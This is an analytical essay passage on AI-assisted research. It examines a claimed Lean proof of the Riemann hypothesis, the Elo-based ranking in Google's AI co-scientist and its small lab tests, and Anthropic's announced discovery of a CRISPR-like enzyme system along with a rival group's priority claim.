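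Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced on 20 November, is a more extreme case. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and would determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers. Several checkers protect against a bug in any one of them, but not against a formal statement that doesn't match the hypothesis. Maynard put the chance that the proof is correct at 98% or 99%.

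Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had supplied and that his summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, arguing that having a proof is now separate from understanding it and that work on the hypothesis can now begin.

Calegari's point is good when opinion was divided or wrong, because a reliable answer tells mathematicians which direction to work in. For example, nobody will spend another decade trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture. The point is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, which almost everyone already believed and many published results assume. A proof puts those results on firm ground, but mathematicians mainly wanted to know why the hypothesis is true, hoping to use the ideas elsewhere.

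Understanding a result can also lead to further discoveries. Most of FunSearch's gain on the growth rate of cap sets came after people read its program, which was short enough to follow. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier–Stokes proof could help his field in a similar way, but only after "some serious re-writing".

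## Hypotheses tested in the laboratory: the AI co-scientist and Claude's enzyme claim

A computer can recheck a Lean proof without human help, but testing a biological hypothesis takes cells, chemicals and often weeks of human work. A language model can write hundreds of hypotheses in that time, so people or other models have to choose a few to test. If they discard a true hypothesis, no experiment will correct the mistake.

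Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, 10 of them true, and a laboratory can test 20. If it picks them at random, it will test 0.2 true ones on average. Now suppose eight of the true hypotheses look familiar and two look strange, and a ranking gives each familiar one a 50% chance of reaching the top 20 but each strange one only a 2% chance. The laboratory will then test about four true hypotheses per round, 20 times as many as before, but it will need about 25 rounds to test a true one that looks strange. It probably wouldn't notice the problem, because it learns nothing about the hypotheses it doesn't test.

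### The co-scientist's tournament

Google's AI co-scientist uses a language model both to write hypotheses and to choose among them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe a version built on Gemini 2.0. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and several agents with different instructions work on it:

- The generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes hypotheses.
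- The reflection agent reviews them. A quick first review discards those that look wrong or already known. Later reviews search the literature and check a hypothesis's assumptions one by one.
- The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs.
- The evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the best ones and enters the results as new competitors.

Two further agents group similar hypotheses and summarise recurring criticisms for the others.

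The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A's new rating is R_A + K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one match counts. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. If K is 32, a common value in chess, the winner of a match between two newcomers rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184. A hypothesis with a lead of 200 points should win 76% of the time.

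The language model judges every match. It simulates a debate over several turns for highly rated hypotheses and makes a single quick comparison for the others. An unusual hypothesis that loses its first few matches will therefore be judged less carefully in later ones.

*EvoScientist* (2026), which describes another system with an Elo tournament, argues that comparing pairs can produce a stable ranking even when single judgments are noisy. This is true of random noise, which averages out over many matches, but not of a consistent preference. If the judge prefers a familiar hypothesis to an equally good unfamiliar one 60% of the time, the unfamiliar one will settle about 70 Elo points lower, and more matches won't close the gap.

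Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The highest-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. This shows that higher ratings go with correct answers when the answers are already known, but not that the ratings can identify a true hypothesis nobody has tested. In a separate evaluation, experts gave the system's output on 11 research goals 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. These scores were higher than those of the other models in the comparison, but they are opinions about untested ideas.

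### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

The laboratory tests were small:

| Hypotheses tested | Number tested | Number with the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs with some earlier laboratory evidence | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs without such evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Targets for drugs against liver scarring | 3 | 2 |

The co-scientist looked for existing drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts chose which of its top suggestions to test, so the results reflect human selection as well as the tournament. The researchers exposed leukaemia cells to different doses and measured the IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' viability, which is lower for more potent drugs. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 7 nanomolar. Among the suggestions without earlier evidence, only the experimental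 compound KIRA6 worked, with an IC50 of 13 nanomolar in the most sensitive type of cell.

One success in three is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The researchers also reported no comparison with randomly chosen drugs, which matters because many compounds that interfere with cell growth will kill cancer cells in a dish. The co-scientist had proposed KIRA6 because it blocks a protein that helps cells cope with stress. But researchers had shown in 2019 that KIRA6 also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that can drive this leukaemia. The experiment therefore supports the claim that KIRA6 harms these cells, but it doesn't establish whether the co-scientist's explanation is right. These tests also don't show that KIRA6 would help a patient.

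*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that, with such systems, people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready for testing for a broader discovery. It also notes that the researchers later tested combinations of leukaemia drugs. Their revised paper appeared in Nature on 19 May 2026, alongside one on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia, both teams stress that a scientist would always be involved.

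The liver experiment used organoids, small liver-like tissues grown from human cells. The co-scientist proposed three targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and drugs against two of the three reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the experiment, had also picked two targets from the literature, and neither worked. With so few targets, the difference could be chance. If two of five targets work, a random split of the five into groups of three and two puts both successes in the group of three 30% of the time.

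It is also doubtful that the liver result was new to the world. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that researchers already knew that these drugs act against scarring. If so, the experiment confirmed a hypothesis that was already largely in the literature.

### The gene-transfer test

José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London gave the co-scientist a question they had already answered in the laboratory, though they had not yet published the answer. It concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that sit in bacterial genomes and travel between cells. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but not the tail it needs to attach to a bacterium. It takes a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Most tails fit only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that nearly identical cf-PICIs occurred in several species.

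Over about ten years of work, the team had shown experimentally that cf-PICIs can use tails from phages that infect different species, and that each new kind of tail lets them enter another kind of bacterium. The co-scientist took two days to produce a ranked list of hypotheses, and the first was essentially the team's finding. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

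New Scientist then reported that the scientists had given the system a paper they had published in 2023. Its title already states that this family of DNA elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the team thought cf-PICIs took tails only from phages that infect the same species. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

The supplied paper makes the achievement smaller, but the co-scientist did more than copy it. A reader who knew that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, that tails determine which bacteria a particle can enter, and that the same cf-PICIs occur in several species still needed one more inference. The team took some time to make it, perhaps because they believed that each cf-PICI used only tails from its own host's phages. The co-scientist combined the three facts without that assumption, or at least ranked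 a hypothesis without it first.

The design was a good test of novelty because the answer was unpublished and independent experiments had already confirmed it. It is also a good test of ranking, but one question isn't enough, since a random ordering of five hypotheses that include the correct one will put it first 20% of the time. The team's ten years also aren't comparable to the co-scientist's two days, because the team spent much of its time finding these elements and doing experiments. The co-scientist did no experiments, and without the team's results nobody would have known that its first hypothesis was right.

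### How Claude found the repeats

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in phages, working autonomously with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes.

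Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they wanted a language model for this in their technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. An ordinary search program sorts DNA by features that people choose in advance, so it misses oddities they didn't think of. Human experts can notice them, but they can't read billions of sequences.

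*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. Claude rejected more than 99% of the candidates before any experiment, and could easily have missed an unusual system among them.

The agents had instructions to look for unknown partner genes next to the enzymes, with no mention of repeats. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* (2026), a supervising agent then sent another agent to examine the DNA beside an unusual group of enzymes. That agent read the DNA directly as a string of letters and noticed a short motif that recurred at regular distances. It then measured the spacing, compared it with known systems and searched the literature.

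Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. Its resemblance to CRISPR is limited because the gaps between the repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and it lacks the genes that make CRISPR's cutting proteins.

Anthropic's scientists looked at published data from a 2022 experiment in which the phage SA1 infected bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, short RNAs from the repeats accounted for up to 8% of all the RNA made from the phage's DNA. The scientists then put the repeats into the common laboratory bacterium *E. coli*, which also produced short RNAs from them. But Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) points out that the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses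 these RNAs.

The experiment therefore confirmed that cells copy the repeats into RNA, but it did not show that ART edits genes. Anthropic acknowledged that it doesn't know what ART does, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected "a new gene editing mechanism". In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found them "genuinely intriguing".

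### The Copenhagen group's account

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* (2026) reports that he told The New York Times he had first found the enzymes in 2022. He also said that his group had analysed the same 2022 infection experiment and identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement.

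Mestre had also used Claude for the previous three years and had uploaded drafts of his doctoral thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used the drafts to train later models. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his, not just work on a related system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which republishes the Times report, presents his account as a challenge to the claim that Claude made the discovery on its own.

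Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. It had acknowledged from the start that others had identified the enzyme, but claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* (2026) concludes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

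Both accounts can be true. Claude's literature search could not have found an unpublished manuscript, so the system could look new even though a group in Copenhagen already knew about it. If Mestre's description is accurate, the finding was not new to the world, but it may still have been new to Claude. Anthropic was the first to make it public. Two groups studying the same enzyme family with the same public data could also easily reach the same result independently.

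The session transcripts support Anthropic's account, because they show the agent finding the pattern in the DNA. Yoon and colleagues also linked this finding to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a model that had learned about the repeats in training might be more likely to look in the right place without mentioning why. Feng and colleagues could not rule out the same hidden influence in their work on Erdős problems.

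Outsiders can't check whether the drafts were in the training data. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 so that it can train on the chats of users who allow it, so it would help to know what kind of account Mestre had and which settings he chose. An independent auditor could search the training data for distinctive sentences from his drafts, and could also test whether the model gives those sentences a higher probability than similar sentences Mestre never uploaded. A clear difference would suggest the model had seen them. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a model can learn a fact without remembering the wording.

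### Do reviewers penalise or overrate new ideas?

People seem to penalise unusual proposals. In a 2016 study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, 142 researchers each scored 15 diabetes research proposals. They gave lower scores to the more novel proposals, with novelty measured by unusual combinations of keywords. The study could not show whether the lower scores were a mistake, because nobody carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked.

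The evidence points more towards language models overrating novelty, mainly because they miss earlier work. In a 2025 evaluation, Joeran Beel and colleagues found that Sakana AI's AI Scientist had labelled well-known methods as new. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers, and the experts judged that 24% paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. Automatic checks were poor at catching this.

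Models may also mark down hypotheses that contradict most of their training text, but none of these studies tests this. A direct test would need many questions like the one from Penadés and Costa. Laboratories could submit confirmed but unpublished results, some surprising, together with hypotheses that had failed. If a model ranked the surprising true results lower than equally well-supported ordinary ones, it would be penalising novelty.

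The best evidence on how ideas fare after they are rated comes from research on language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes ideas that reviewers judge novel from ideas that hold up when tested. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had experts rate research ideas from a language model and from human researchers, without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 10, the experts gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

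In a 2025 follow-up, the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 human ones, assigned at random. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. The model's ideas lost their initial lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

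This is strong evidence that a good first impression can mislead, though it covers one field, a fairly small number of projects and a model from 2024. The second reviews were still opinions, but the reviewers had experimental results by then.

Replacing the experts with a model would not have fixed the first round of ratings. When Si and colleagues split the expert reviewers into two groups and compared which ideas each rated best and worst, the groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best model judge agreed with the experts 53% of the time.

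### Ranking compared with experiment

Models can do better when they learn from the results of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues gave models pairs of competing research ideas and asked which had performed better in published tests. Leading models did no better than chance. The researchers also trained a model on the outcomes of earlier pairs and let it search the literature. In one field, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. It was about as accurate on unpublished ideas, so its accuracy did not come simply from memorizing published results.

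Models did well in neuroscience too. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and experts two versions of a paper's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. But this test used results that researchers had already thought worth testing and publishing. It doesn't measure how well a model would choose among thousands of untested hypotheses, most of them false.

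Such a ranking extends the pattern of past results, so it is least reliable for a hypothesis that breaks it. An experiment can contradict both the ranking and the literature, as the Imperial team's did when it overturned their own belief about tails. But an experiment tests only what it was designed to test, and its result can also mislead, for instance if a drug works on cells in a dish but not in a patient.

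A laboratory could set aside some tests for hypotheses that look strange, but it would give up ordinary discoveries to do so. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, suppose 100 look strange, including the two true ones. Using 2 of the 20 tests on hypotheses picked at random from those 100 would add an average of 0.04 strange discoveries per round and lose about 0.4 ordinary ones. That is worthwhile only if a strange discovery is worth more than ten ordinary ones, as CRISPR probably was, or if a cheaper first experiment can cover many more of the strange hypotheses.
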